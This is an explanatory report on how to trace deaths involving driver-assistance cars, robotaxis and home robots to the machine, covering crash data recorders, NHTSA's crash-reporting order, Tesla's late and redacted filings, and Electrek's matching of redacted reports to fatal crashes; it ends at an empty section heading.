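# Deaths involving self-driving cars and home robots that are hard to trace to the machine

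## How a machine's part in a death can go unnoticed

Attribution means establishing what part, if any, a machine's behaviour played in a death. The machine's part was obvious in 1979, when a one-ton robot at a Ford casting plant struck and killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker who had climbed into a storage rack because the robot was running too slowly. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) calls this reportedly the first time a robot killed a person. It is harder to tell when a car that steers itself hits a stopped vehicle at night, because the wreckage looks the same as if a driver had been looking at a phone. Police, doctors and coroners may then record an ordinary crash, a medical episode or a fall, without mentioning the machine.

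People may also make the opposite mistake and blame the software because it was switched on, when the real cause was the driver's heart attack. Either mistake leaves the real cause in place, and if people miss the machine's part, a dangerous product stays in use.

### Who is driving

Engineers and regulators sort automated cars into six levels, introduced by the standards body SAE International in 2014. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education group, groups the levels by who is driving. At Levels 0 to 2, the human is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. Level 0 features, such as automatic emergency braking, warn or help for a moment. Level 1 features steer or control speed, and Level 2 features do both at once while the human supervises. At Levels 3 to 5, the human is not driving while the feature is on, but at Level 3 the human must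 take over when the car requests it. A driverless taxi that works only in one city is Level 4. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, in all conditions.

"Driver assistance" here means Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or Ford's BlueCruise. "Automated driving system" means Levels 3 to 5, as it does for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). When a car swerves under driver assistance, a human is responsible for noticing and correcting it, but an empty robotaxi has no such human. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that automated driving systems also tend to have good recording and data links, whereas driver assistance is mostly in private cars, whose makers may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them.

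A home robot uses its own sensors to move around a home or handle things in it. Vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are the familiar kinds, and some companies are developing robots with arms or legs to fetch things and tidy up. These robots have no driver, and often nobody is watching them. *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) describes a 2015 case in South Korea in which a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Paramedics had to help her, but she survived and could explain what had happened.

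### Five questions, in order

An investigator has to answer these:

1. Was a machine present and engaged, meaning switched on at the time or within a stated period before?
2. What did it sense, and what did it command?
3. Would the death have happened without that behaviour?
4. Which component, decision or instruction produced the behaviour?
5. Who is responsible?

Knowing that a driving system was on does not establish what part it played in a death. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent body that investigates selected accidents but cannot regulate, covered two American crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation system, was engaged in both. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed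 the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and two people died.

Only part of what the San Antonio car sensed is known. Its emergency braking was available but did not activate because the system had not detected a hazard. The module that should have stored the details, including which sensors had picked up the Honda and with what confidence, recorded no data from the crash.

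The third question is even harder to answer. The NTSB found that at 45 mph the Philadelphia car's safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or soften the impact. But that finding is about speed, and no one can say what would have happened without BlueCruise. The impaired driver, traveling at 72 mph, might have hit the stopped cars anyway, or she might have watched the road because she had to.

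The NTSB pointed to design limits to explain the behaviour. The cars' collision-avoidance systems likely could not handle approaching a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. Ford had also designed its driver-monitoring software to reset the distraction timer when the driver glanced at the road for 0.2 seconds. The San Antonio driver looked at the centre screen for about four of the last five seconds before the crash, and the software classed him as attentive throughout.

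Responsibility is also shared among several parties. The NTSB's findings covered one Ford driver's distraction, the other Ford driver's impairment, alcohol in the driver of the stationary Honda, Ford's design choices and NHTSA's failure to set rules.

### What a car records

Most of the evidence in such cases comes from two kinds of record. One is the event data recorder, a unit usually inside the airbag controller that saves a few seconds of data around a crash. It keeps the data only if the impact is violent enough to cross a threshold or fire an airbag. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5 per cent of model-year 2021 light vehicles have one. Under the long-standing US rule, it records speed, accelerator and brake use twice a second for the five seconds before the crash, while steering angle is optional. Carmakers must put a download tool on the market, so police can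 read the unit themselves, as they did in San Antonio.

The rule does not require recorders to log whether driver assistance was on, though some makers include this anyway. Firey's *NHTSA Crash Investigation Sampling System Event Data Recorder Data Element Benchmarking Study* (2025) compared recorders from 15 manufacturers and found that eight logged the status of adaptive cruise control and none logged the status of automatically commanded steering. NHTSA has since decided to lengthen the recording to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. The change, set out in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), will be phased in between September 2028 and September 2031 for most manufacturers and adds no requirement to record driver assistance.

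Telematics are data that a vehicle or robot sends to its maker over a wireless link. Their contents depend on why the maker collects them. Ford built its telematics programs to evaluate BlueCruise, not to detect crashes, and they did not transmit airbag deployment. In the San Antonio crash, data from the program that continuously tracked BlueCruise ended five and a half minutes before impact, though a separate stream included two eyes-off-road alerts from the last half-minute.

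### Why the machine's part stays hidden

Deaths of this kind look like common accidents, because cars also drift off roads when drivers fall asleep, drink or fall ill. The Finnish Crash Data Institute's *Fit-to-Drive Report 2021* (2021) attributes 141 of 907 fatal motor accidents in Finland between 2014 and 2018 to a sudden attack of illness in the driver. According to sciencenorway.no's *Researchers found something surprising when deceased drivers were autopsied*, the physician Jan Mario Breen examined autopsies of people killed in traffic in south-east Norway and found that 70 per cent of the drivers over 55 who were at fault in collisions had narrowed coronary arteries, signs of old heart attacks or changes in the brain. Illness is therefore a serious rival explanation when an investigator suspects software. A narrowed artery does not show that the driver had a heart attack, but it gives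 the pathologist a plausible cause of death, and the pathologist may look no further.

People at the scene also can't see whether software was in control. Officers find a steering wheel, pedals and a person in the driver's seat, who may be dead or may not mention the automation. The NTSB concluded that, without Ford's help, neither local police nor its own investigators could have determined that BlueCruise was on in the two Ford crashes.

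Data can also be missing, or readable only by the maker. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had stopped the module in the San Antonio car from recording, but police footage showed the car's hazard lights still flashing after the crash, and the NTSB never established why the module had not recorded. Ford needed a special tool from its supplier to read the driver-monitoring module. These gaps can arise without bad faith, and a maker may not know that there is anything to look for. US companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but they can report only the ones they hear about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB called.

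The hardest cases to trace are probably those where the harm is indirect. A robotaxi can delay an ambulance without touching the patient, and a home robot that leaves something on the stairs may be back on its charger when somebody falls. Driver assistance can do indirect harm even when it works as designed, because people stop watching the road, and there is then no broken part to find after a crash. The NTSB named overreliance on automation in both Ford crashes and cites numerous studies in which drivers did other things more often with Level 2 assistance switched on.

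### Faults, tampering and learned behaviour

When the machine did contribute to the death, the fourth question has three different kinds of answer. One is an accidental fault, where a part or piece of code did not work as its makers intended, such as a worn steering joint or a programming error. Investigators can look for physical damage, stored fault codes and the same failure in other vehicles.

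Tampering means that somebody deliberately altered the machine, what its sensors received, or the records afterwards. The useful evidence is whether the installed software matches the maker's copy, and who had access. In a comment on the 2026 NHTSA rule, a vehicle-technology group of the engineers' association IEEE warned that outsiders could delete or obtain recorder data after a crash, and asked for encrypted locks. The group was describing a weakness and did not report a case, so an investigator needs positive signs of interference before suspecting tampering, and the San Antonio module shows that a gap in the data is not enough.

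A machine can contribute to a death through unwanted behaviour it learned in training, without a breakage or an intruder. Developers train much of the software that interprets camera images on examples instead of writing out rules, so it can respond in ways that nobody chose. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that gives an 83 per cent probability that a pedestrian occupies part of a video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26 per cent for a person and 67 per cent for a road sign. An inspection of the wreck will not reveal this kind of error. Counterfactual replay can help, by running the recorded situation again with one thing changed to see whether the harm would still have occurred. That works only if somebody saved the sensor data and the exact software version.

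### An invented case: the empty road

Suppose a woman is driving home alone at two in the morning with driver assistance engaged. At a gentle bend, the car goes straight, leaves the road and hits a tree, killing her. There are no witnesses or skid marks, and four explanations are possible.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| She fell asleep | Cabin camera images of closed eyes over some time; attention alerts with no response | Driver steering or braking in the last seconds |
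| She fell ill | Autopsy evidence of a fresh heart attack or stroke, or of death before the impact | A clean autopsy, though some fatal heart rhythms leave no trace |
| The steering failed | Damage that the impact does not explain; fault codes; wheels that did not follow the commanded angle | Wheels that followed every command |
| The software erred | Logs of a misread road edge and a command to go straight on; the same command in replay | Logs of a correct command, or of assistance already switched off |

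The event data recorder alone cannot distinguish the four, because steady speed and no braking fit all of them. Even the steering trace, if there is one, may begin too late. A study for NHTSA found that five seconds of data missed the start of the driver's steering in 88 per cent of road-departure crashes. The true figure may be lower, because the study counted a miss whenever the wheel was already turned when the data began, as it would be on a bend.

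An investigator needs both the body and the cabin camera to tell sleep from illness, and a single image is not enough. The San Antonio car took one photograph of its driver, two seconds before impact. His left eye appeared closed and his right only partly open. The photograph alone suggests he was dozing off, but according to the gaze data he was glancing back and forth between the screen and the road.

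Investigators can distinguish a steering fault from a software error only by comparing the angle the software commanded with the angle the wheels took. Firey found no event data recorder that logged the status of commanded steering, so investigators need data from the maker's own modules. If those modules failed to record, the proper finding may be "undetermined".

Both explanations can also be true. She may have been asleep when the software misread the bend, so evidence for one does not rule out the other.

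### When nobody answers for the loss

Even if the investigator finds that the software misread the bend, it may be unclear who should answer for it. Burton and colleagues call this the responsibility gap. On the usual view, people deserve blame for an outcome only if they had control over it and could understand what was likely to follow. When a system learns from examples and works on unpredictable roads, both its makers and its users have less control over what it does and are less able to predict what will happen. Burton and colleagues quote the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who first described the gap, as writing that "no one has enough control over the machine's actions".

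Replacing a human worker with a machine can also leave a gap in liability. If a delivery company's employee drives carelessly and kills someone, English law makes the employer liable as well. If an automated system replaces the employee, the family loses that claim against the company, because a machine is not a legal person and cannot commit a civil wrong. The family can sue the manufacturer instead, but they must prove a defect, and the manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product. The family may therefore receive no compensation. Britain closed this gap for automated vehicles in 2018 by making insurers liable, but that law does not cover other machines.

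Smart and colleagues reply that the search for fault should focus instead on what people can control. Developers cannot foresee everything a complex system will do, but they and the companies that build it into products can decide how thoroughly to test it and how plainly to state its limits. On the empty road, that means asking whether those responsible for each duty met it: whether the developer told the carmaker how its sensors might misread a road edge, whether "stay in the lane" became the right instructions in code, whether anyone tested unlit bends, and whether the driver got a clear warning.

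This seems to answer the claim that nobody could be at fault, but it helps the family less in practice. To show that a developer should have tested for unlit bends, the family must first show that the software misread one, and the manufacturer holds the logs that could prove it, if they exist. Smart and colleagues also think that in some contexts there are compelling arguments for making manufacturers pay regardless of fault.

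## The US crash-reporting order and what it misses

Since 2021, the US Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving to NHTSA. The agency posts the reports online, so the public can learn something about these crashes without suing the manufacturer. But a crash can be missing from the public file, or its report can lack the useful details.

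### Who reports, and which crashes count

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served with a copy, including carmakers, robotaxi developers and suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia. It does not require drivers to report anything.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's vehicle doesn't have to touch anything if its steering, braking or acceleration allegedly contributed to someone else's impact. The crash must have happened on a public road, and the automation must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. The company's reporting duty depends on the harm and the kind of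 system.

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deployment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
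| Only property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something |

A death counts whether the person was in any of the vehicles or on foot. The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, which may be long after it happened. Notice can come from any source, including a newspaper story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, and the company must act on it even if it has not verified the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

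Before the 2025 amendment, people speculated publicly that the new administration would repeal the order, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA kept the order but relaxed its reporting requirements. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a death, a hospital trip or a struck pedestrian, and they no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. NHTSA also stopped collecting reports of Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away. That change removes no deaths from the data, but it may remove milder crashes that would have exposed a fault before it killed somebody.

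NHTSA needs approval from the White House budget office to keep collecting the reports. It requested a three-year extension in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a Federal Register notice published in May. The order then named 106 companies, and NHTSA expected about 3,700 Level 2 reports and 5,400 automated-driving reports a year. It had received fourteen public comments, many proposing changes, but decided to leave the order unchanged.

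### Thirty seconds or five

NHTSA looks at the 30 seconds before a crash because control can pass between the system and the driver in that time. If a car under driver assistance steers towards a barrier, the driver might wrench the wheel and switch the system off two seconds before impact. A record of the car's state at the moment of impact would then show a human driving. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's BlueCruise module logged hands-free driving up to the impact and "Off" just after it, according to the NTSB. Anyone who checked only the later reading would have concluded that the system wasn't involved.

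Drivers can also be wrong about whether the system is driving, which NHTSA calls mode confusion. The order treats a system as engaged if the driver tried to switch it on but could not, because the driver may have believed it was driving.

Tesla uses a shorter window than the order's thirty seconds in the statistics it publishes about Full Self-Driving. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA that drew on a Reuters investigation, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected that Tesla counts a crash only if the system was active at impact or within the previous five seconds (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). At 70 mph a car covers about 500 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in thirty. If the driver in the example had grabbed the wheel eight seconds before impact, swerved, lost control and hit a truck, the company would have to report the crash to NHTSA, but Tesla's method would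 leave it out of the published statistics.

Tesla's five-second limit also appears in UN Regulation 171, an international rule on driver assistance. Under that rule, manufacturers must notify the authorities of safety-critical events if the system was on within the previous five seconds. The main US carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), wants NHTSA to adopt the same limit. A longer window brings in crashes that have little to do with the software. For example, a crash would have to be reported even if the driver switched the system off at a motorway exit, drove normally for 25 seconds and then ran a red light.

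The 30-second limit seems right for NHTSA's purpose, because engineers can discard an irrelevant report but can't examine a crash that nobody reported. A company measuring how safely its system drives has a better reason to exclude the red-light crash, though a five-second limit also excludes the swerve. Neither the senators nor the carmakers estimated how many crashes fall between five and 30 seconds, so it is hard to know how much the choice of limit changes Tesla's figures. NHTSA kept the 30-second limit, partly to compare new reports with old ones, and asked for more research.

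The window also covers more time before a crash than many onboard records do. Event data recorders generally save the last five seconds, and Ford's BlueCruise module saved two, so the company needs other logs to find out what the car was doing 20 seconds before the crash. In the Philadelphia crash, a telematics message sent about 23 seconds before the impact happened to show that BlueCruise was on.

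### From the crash to the public file

A company must learn of a crash before it can report it, and companies differ greatly in how they find out. The NTSB counted the Level 2 reports filed between July 2021 and December 2025. Tesla filed 2,439, about 85 per cent of the total, and 83 per cent of Tesla's reports listed telematics as the source. Ford filed 35, of which only two listed telematics, and in one of those two the driver had reported the crash to Ford. Nine carmakers filed fewer than ten reports each.

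More than half of new 2023 models from nine other large manufacturers could steer and control speed together, so these companies' low crash totals are probably due in large part to crashes they never heard about. The totals therefore don't show that Teslas crash far more often. The NTSB concluded that the file likely does not reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes in the United States.

A company that relies on telematics can miss a crash if the impact destroys the equipment that sends the signal. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communication systems may affect what it captures. The senators' letter cites the safety researcher Philip Koopman for the claim that Tesla has reportedly received no data after multiple fatal crashes. If so, automatic reporting is least reliable for the most violent crashes. But police, reporters and lawyers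 also look into deaths, and any of them can give the company notice, so a lost signal may delay a report more often than it prevents one.

Whether someone tells the manufacturer about a crash depends on luck, though. Ford heard about the Philadelphia crash because a state police officer happened to ask an NTSB investigator whether the agency had experience with BlueCruise. The car had automatically started an emergency call about two seconds after the impact, and the call went through about seven minutes later. It reported the car's speed and the airbag deployment, but it was not set up to report whether BlueCruise was on. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to equip new Level 2 cars with telematics that alert the manufacturer to reportable crashes.

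Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests products, argues that the order rewards companies for not looking for crashes. A manufacturer must report only crashes it has notice of, so it can collect driving data to improve its product, collect nothing about crashes, and have nothing to report to NHTSA. Consumer Reports wants companies that can technically monitor their cars to be required to identify their crashes. NHTSA replied that notice already covers information from any source, not just telematics. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that receives no information about a crash still has nothing to report. NHTSA partly checks for missing reports by comparing the filings with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

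A company that knows about a crash may still not know whether the system was on. The module may have burned or, as in San Antonio, recorded nothing. The order allows the company to submit what it has by the deadline, explain why it cannot answer a question and update the engagement status later. If the report leaves the status unknown, NHTSA learns that somebody died in a car with the technology, but not whether the technology was driving. A company may also report a crash and later learn that the system was off. The NTSB found 35 Ford reports in NHTSA's archived data but only 31 in the charts on NHTSA's website, and thought NHTSA had probably decided that some did not belong.

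NHTSA then publishes the report in a monthly update, without personal details or anything the company has claimed as confidential business information. A company may claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. To withhold part of the narrative, it must bracket the specific words and send NHTSA a separate request with its reasons. The public version replaces those words with a redaction label.

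NHTSA's staff see the unredacted text, so they can still spot a defect. But redactions can prevent everyone else from telling whether a driver struggled with the steering wheel or ran a red light long after switching the system off. State road agencies have the same problem as the public, because NHTSA cannot give them the withheld text.

The filings do lead to investigations. When NHTSA (2026) stepped up an inquiry into how well Tesla's system detects that its view of the road has degraded, it listed seven crashes by report number and six more recent incidents that might be related.

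### The audit of Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting, covering an estimated 2.6 million vehicles. *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (NHTSA, 2025), which opened the audit, states that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Under the rules at the time, most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Some of the late reports arrived in a batch and others on a rolling basis.

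Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it told NHTSA it had fixed. Bloomberg reported that Tesla had not immediately responded to a request for comment. The explanation is plausible because Tesla learns of most crashes automatically, so one fault in its data systems could hide many crashes at once. However, NHTSA and Tesla might disagree about when Tesla had notice of a crash. If the data had reached Tesla's servers but nobody had looked at it, NHTSA might date the notice from the data's arrival, whereas Tesla might date it from when an employee found the crash.

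In October 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which lists more than 100 crash reports by number. For each one, NHTSA asked on what date Tesla first received notice and why there was a gap between the crash and the report. Tesla had given the source of some reports as "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA asked what every employee involved had done to discover those crashes.

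NHTSA also used the letter to test the explanation about data collection, asking for a chronology of system outages since August 2021, including failures in database searches and in the flow of telematics. Preliminary information had suggested that faulty communication from modules in the cars might have affected some reports, so NHTSA asked which modules and which crashes were involved. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching its older data and whether any other data source might still be incomplete.

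Two of the questions concerned crashes that Tesla's data might never confirm. NHTSA asked what Tesla does when a complaint or lawsuit alleges something its telematics do not support. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and that, according to a headline in *The Independent*, Tesla blamed on a drunk driver. The duty to report depends on whether the system was engaged, not on who caused the crash, so Tesla may have had to report it even if the driver was drunk.

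Late reports can delay the search for defects. Report 13781-7181, which is on the October list of possibly late filings, describes one of the seven crashes that NHTSA cited in the inquiry into degraded visibility. NHTSA may have received that report later than it should have, although being on the list does not prove that Tesla missed the deadline.

Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025, the day it was due. In the covering letter, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the answers secret permanently. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty, or closed the audit.

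### The argument over secrecy

Tesla argued that its audit answers should stay private because they described how its software works, what data its cars transmit and how it finds and investigates incidents. It said competitors could use this information without paying to develop it, and hostile people might use it to smear the brand. It also said the answers contained vehicle identification numbers that could identify owners. Tesla relied on a 2019 Supreme Court decision under which commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

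Under that test, the information's usefulness to the public does not matter, which helps explain how NHTSA wrote the order. NHTSA warned companies that it would not promise to keep any part of a crash report private except the three items they may ask to keep secret. It reasoned that most of the other information is widely available from police forces and existing crash databases. Requests to keep the three items secret may be refused, and NHTSA tells companies to keep those requests narrow.

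Markey and Blumenthal argue that NHTSA does not enforce this. They write that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details, and they asked NHTSA why it allows the redactions when its chief counsel can apparently reject confidentiality claims. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets but thinks an account of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA has answered that federal law binds it and that it will keep reviewing the withheld material to see whether it can release more.

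Tesla's reasons for confidentiality are more convincing for a description of its data systems than for a statement that a car hit a parked truck in the rain. A narrative may contain both, which is why the order requires companies to bracket the particular words they want withheld. Outside crash reports, a company can claim confidentiality for a whole document. Tesla did this in August 2025 for one response during the visibility inquiry. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version was therefore available.

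### An early warning or a scorecard

The senators' letter began as a complaint about Tesla's claims that Full Self-Driving is much safer than human driving. They objected to the five-second window and to Tesla's comparison of its own airbag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. They wrote that NHTSA could not check such claims from its own data because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. Without the mileage, a count of crashes cannot be converted into a crash rate.

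They also want companies to report dangerous events that don't involve a collision, such as illegal manoeuvres around school buses, sudden stops and interference with emergency vehicles. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance without hitting anything, for instance, the company has no crash to report.

NHTSA had addressed most of this three weeks earlier in response to other comments. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects from individual crashes. It said the order was not currently designed to produce "apples-to-apples" scorecards comparing technologies. It also said that requiring mileage would add work for companies and change the purpose of the reports, and that it can request mileage once it opens an investigation. It refused to require reports of near misses because that would also add work.

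This defence is reasonable for a system meant to spot defects, since a few similar crashes can justify a closer look before anyone has calculated a rate. The defence is weaker for harm without a collision, because NHTSA can ask follow-up questions only about events it knows about. The senators replied that NHTSA's description "confirms the problem", because companies advertise safety statistics that the regulator lacks the data to test.

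Carmakers cite the same weakness to argue for less reporting. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that data without mileage or context are of limited use for analysis, and that collecting them is a greater burden than NHTSA acknowledges. NHTSA allows two hours for each report filed, but companies must first review every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies, and then watch for new facts. Between 2018 and 2022 they sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims a year under older rules, many of them unrelated to driver assistance. Ford's experience gives the argument some support. It told the NTSB that only 8 to 14 per cent of the incidents it initially receives are potentially relevant to the order.

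The Alliance wants to end Level 2 reporting, arguing that the driver remains in control and that NHTSA would still receive consumer complaints and the reports under those older rules. For automated driving systems, it wants to exclude crashes with only minor damage, because a light bump to a car with sensors throughout its bodywork can cost more than $1,000. It also wants the five-day deadline counted in business days.

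NHTSA rejected all of these requests, saying that Level 2 reports had already informed numerous investigations. The carmakers' strongest point is probably the hidden cost of screening crashes, which will grow as more cars have the technology. Their proposal to drop Level 2 reporting is harder to accept, because a consumer complaint depends on an owner who survived and suspects the software, and the owner in the invented empty-road crash died.

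Companies also worry about what people will infer from the crash reports. After the NTSB's findings on the two BlueCruise crashes, Ford pointed out that the investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in the system, according to a CNN story carried by KVIA, a Texas television station. A report filed under the order is not a finding of fault either. But a design can be at fault even when no part is broken, and the NTSB criticised Ford's design.

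### Plans for a permanent rule

The Alliance also objects that NHTSA imposed such a wide duty by order instead of following the usual process of proposing a regulation and taking comments. NHTSA has said it will propose a regulation. According to the law firm Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, the agency announced this plan when the order was still due to expire in April 2026. It was still planning the proposal in May 2026 and does not appear to have published it by early December.

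NHTSA has moved faster on how automated vehicles should behave and look. In a July 2026 interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), its head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans for tests of driving competence. The project's official summary, in the Office of Management and Budget's *View Rule*, also mentions measures to track safety outcomes. These might eventually supply some of what the senators want, but the project covers only automated driving systems, not driver assistance.

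In October NHTSA proposed a new category of vehicle light. According to Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026), it could mark driverless cars with a green-blue glow. A witness who noticed the colour could tell the police that the car had been driving itself. The crash-reporting order will expire in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it or turns it into a regulation first.

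## Fatal Tesla crashes matched to redacted federal reports

In 2026 Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, began matching the redacted crash reports that Tesla files with NHTSA to real crashes. Tesla withholds the crash narrative and the other two items that companies may ask to keep secret, so the public file shows that somebody died, but not who or how. Electrek looked for deaths that police and local news had treated as ordinary accidents and compared them with the few details Tesla leaves visible.

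Electrek's running list, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, included nine crashes as of 15 October 2026, each with one death. It leaves out four crashes from July 2026, with seven deaths, that Electrek had described in September. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. If none of those three had already been counted, the total is 16 crashes and at least 19 deaths. Tesla had told NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged in each crash, but that does not show that it caused the deaths.

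### Matching a report to a death

The public version of a report still gives the city, state, month, vehicle, type of road and speed before the crash. It also gives the time in UTC, the world reference time, which ignores time zones and summer time. Electrek's method has five steps:

1. Find a fatal crash in the local news in the same city and month.
2. Check that the vehicle and the type of collision agree.
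3. Convert the UTC time to local time and compare it with the time police gave.
4. Check that no other fatal Tesla crash in that place and month would fit.
5. Ask the investigating agency for its records.

Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* gives the best example of matching a crash to a redacted federal report. New Jersey State Police said troopers were called to an intersection in Buena Vista Township at about 6:57 p.m. on 6 July 2025. A Tesla Model 3 had failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda Civic, killing the Civic's 82-year-old driver. Tesla's filings list a fatal crash involving a 2019 Model 3 in that township in July 2025, at 22:54 UTC. That was 6:54 p.m. local time, about three minutes before troopers were called. Electrek found no other fatal Tesla crash in the township that month.

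That is a strong match. If crashes were equally likely at any minute of the day, an unrelated one would have about a 1 in 240 chance of falling within three minutes of the time police gave. The true chance is a little higher because crashes are more common at busy hours, but a small township is also unlikely to have had two fatal Tesla crashes in a month.

### How a match could be wrong

Crash times provide weaker support for other matches. Electrek's *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* covers a crash near Vinemont, Alabama. Tesla's time converts to 8:09 p.m., which falls within the troopers' estimate of about 7:40 to 8:46 p.m., but an unrelated crash would fall in that window about one time in 22.

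A crash in Moraine, Ohio, was logged at 00:09 UTC, which was 8:09 p.m. the previous evening in Ohio. For a crash on the last evening of a month, the same shift would put the logged date in the next month, and a searcher who overlooked the time difference could miss the right crash or choose the wrong one.

The check for other crashes that could match the same report depends on news coverage correctly identifying the cars. Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla’s own data confirms* notes that every local outlet called the car in Moraine "a sedan", whereas Tesla's report lists a Model X, which is an SUV. Reporters could also have failed to identify a Tesla in a crash in another town, and a search for Tesla crashes there would miss it.

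Even a crash correctly matched to a federal report may not have involved driver assistance, because Tesla may have filed the report in error. Of the 3,953 Tesla reports that Electrek examined, only one had a readable narrative. In it, Tesla wrote that it had added a 2023 crash in Onamia, Minnesota, by mistake and that neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving was involved. Electrek treats this as proof that Tesla publishes a narrative only when it makes the company look good.

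Electrek saw news of a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, and pointed out that the federal data contained no report of it. The report then appeared in NHTSA's next release. This match is stronger evidence than the others because Electrek picked the crash before it could see the filing, so it could not have searched for a death to fit the details.

### Clute: a medical episode at 104 mph

On the afternoon of 20 May 2026, a Tesla left a road in Clute, Texas, broke through a park fence, hit a disused swimming-pool complex and caught fire. The driver, a 23-year-old school IT technician, died. Police said their preliminary view was that he had suffered a medical episode. According to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*, no police statement or news report gave the car's speed or mentioned driver assistance.

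Tesla also reported that the car was a 2025 Model 3 travelling at 104 mph before the crash, on a road classed as a "Street", with driver assistance "Verified Engaged". According to Electrek, "Verified Engaged" means that Tesla had confirmed from its telematics that the system was on. However, a car at 104 mph covers nearly nine-tenths of a mile in the order's 30-second window, so the label does not establish that the software was steering when the car left the road.

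Electrek suggests three explanations. The software may have been driving in a way that contributed to the crash, although neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving normally reaches 104 mph on a residential street. The speed may be wrong, since companies report their own figures, which are sometimes inconsistent. Or the driver may have fallen ill and pressed the accelerator involuntarily while the system was on. A driver can override an engaged system by pressing the accelerator, as happened in a June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

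The doubt about the speed is reasonable, because Tesla reported 4 mph for the Buena Vista crash, which is hard to reconcile with a collision that killed a man and set off the Tesla's airbags. Electrek thinks that speed was probably recorded at some moment before the impact. If so, the 104 mph reading in Clute may also come from an unknown moment, although the car would still have had to be going fast at some point.

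Everything made public so far fits the explanation that an ill driver pressed the accelerator. If so, the car would probably have sped up with or without driver assistance, and the software would have played little part in the death. If nobody was pressing the pedal, the software set the speed, and Tesla has a serious defect to find.

Evidence from outside Tesla could also help reconcile the police theory with the filing, although Electrek concludes that only Tesla can do so. An autopsy might find signs of illness, and the event data recorder, if it survived the fire, would show police whether the driver was pressing the accelerator just before the impact. Tesla's logs would still be the best evidence of what the software was doing.

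### Standing still on Interstate 4 and Loop 202

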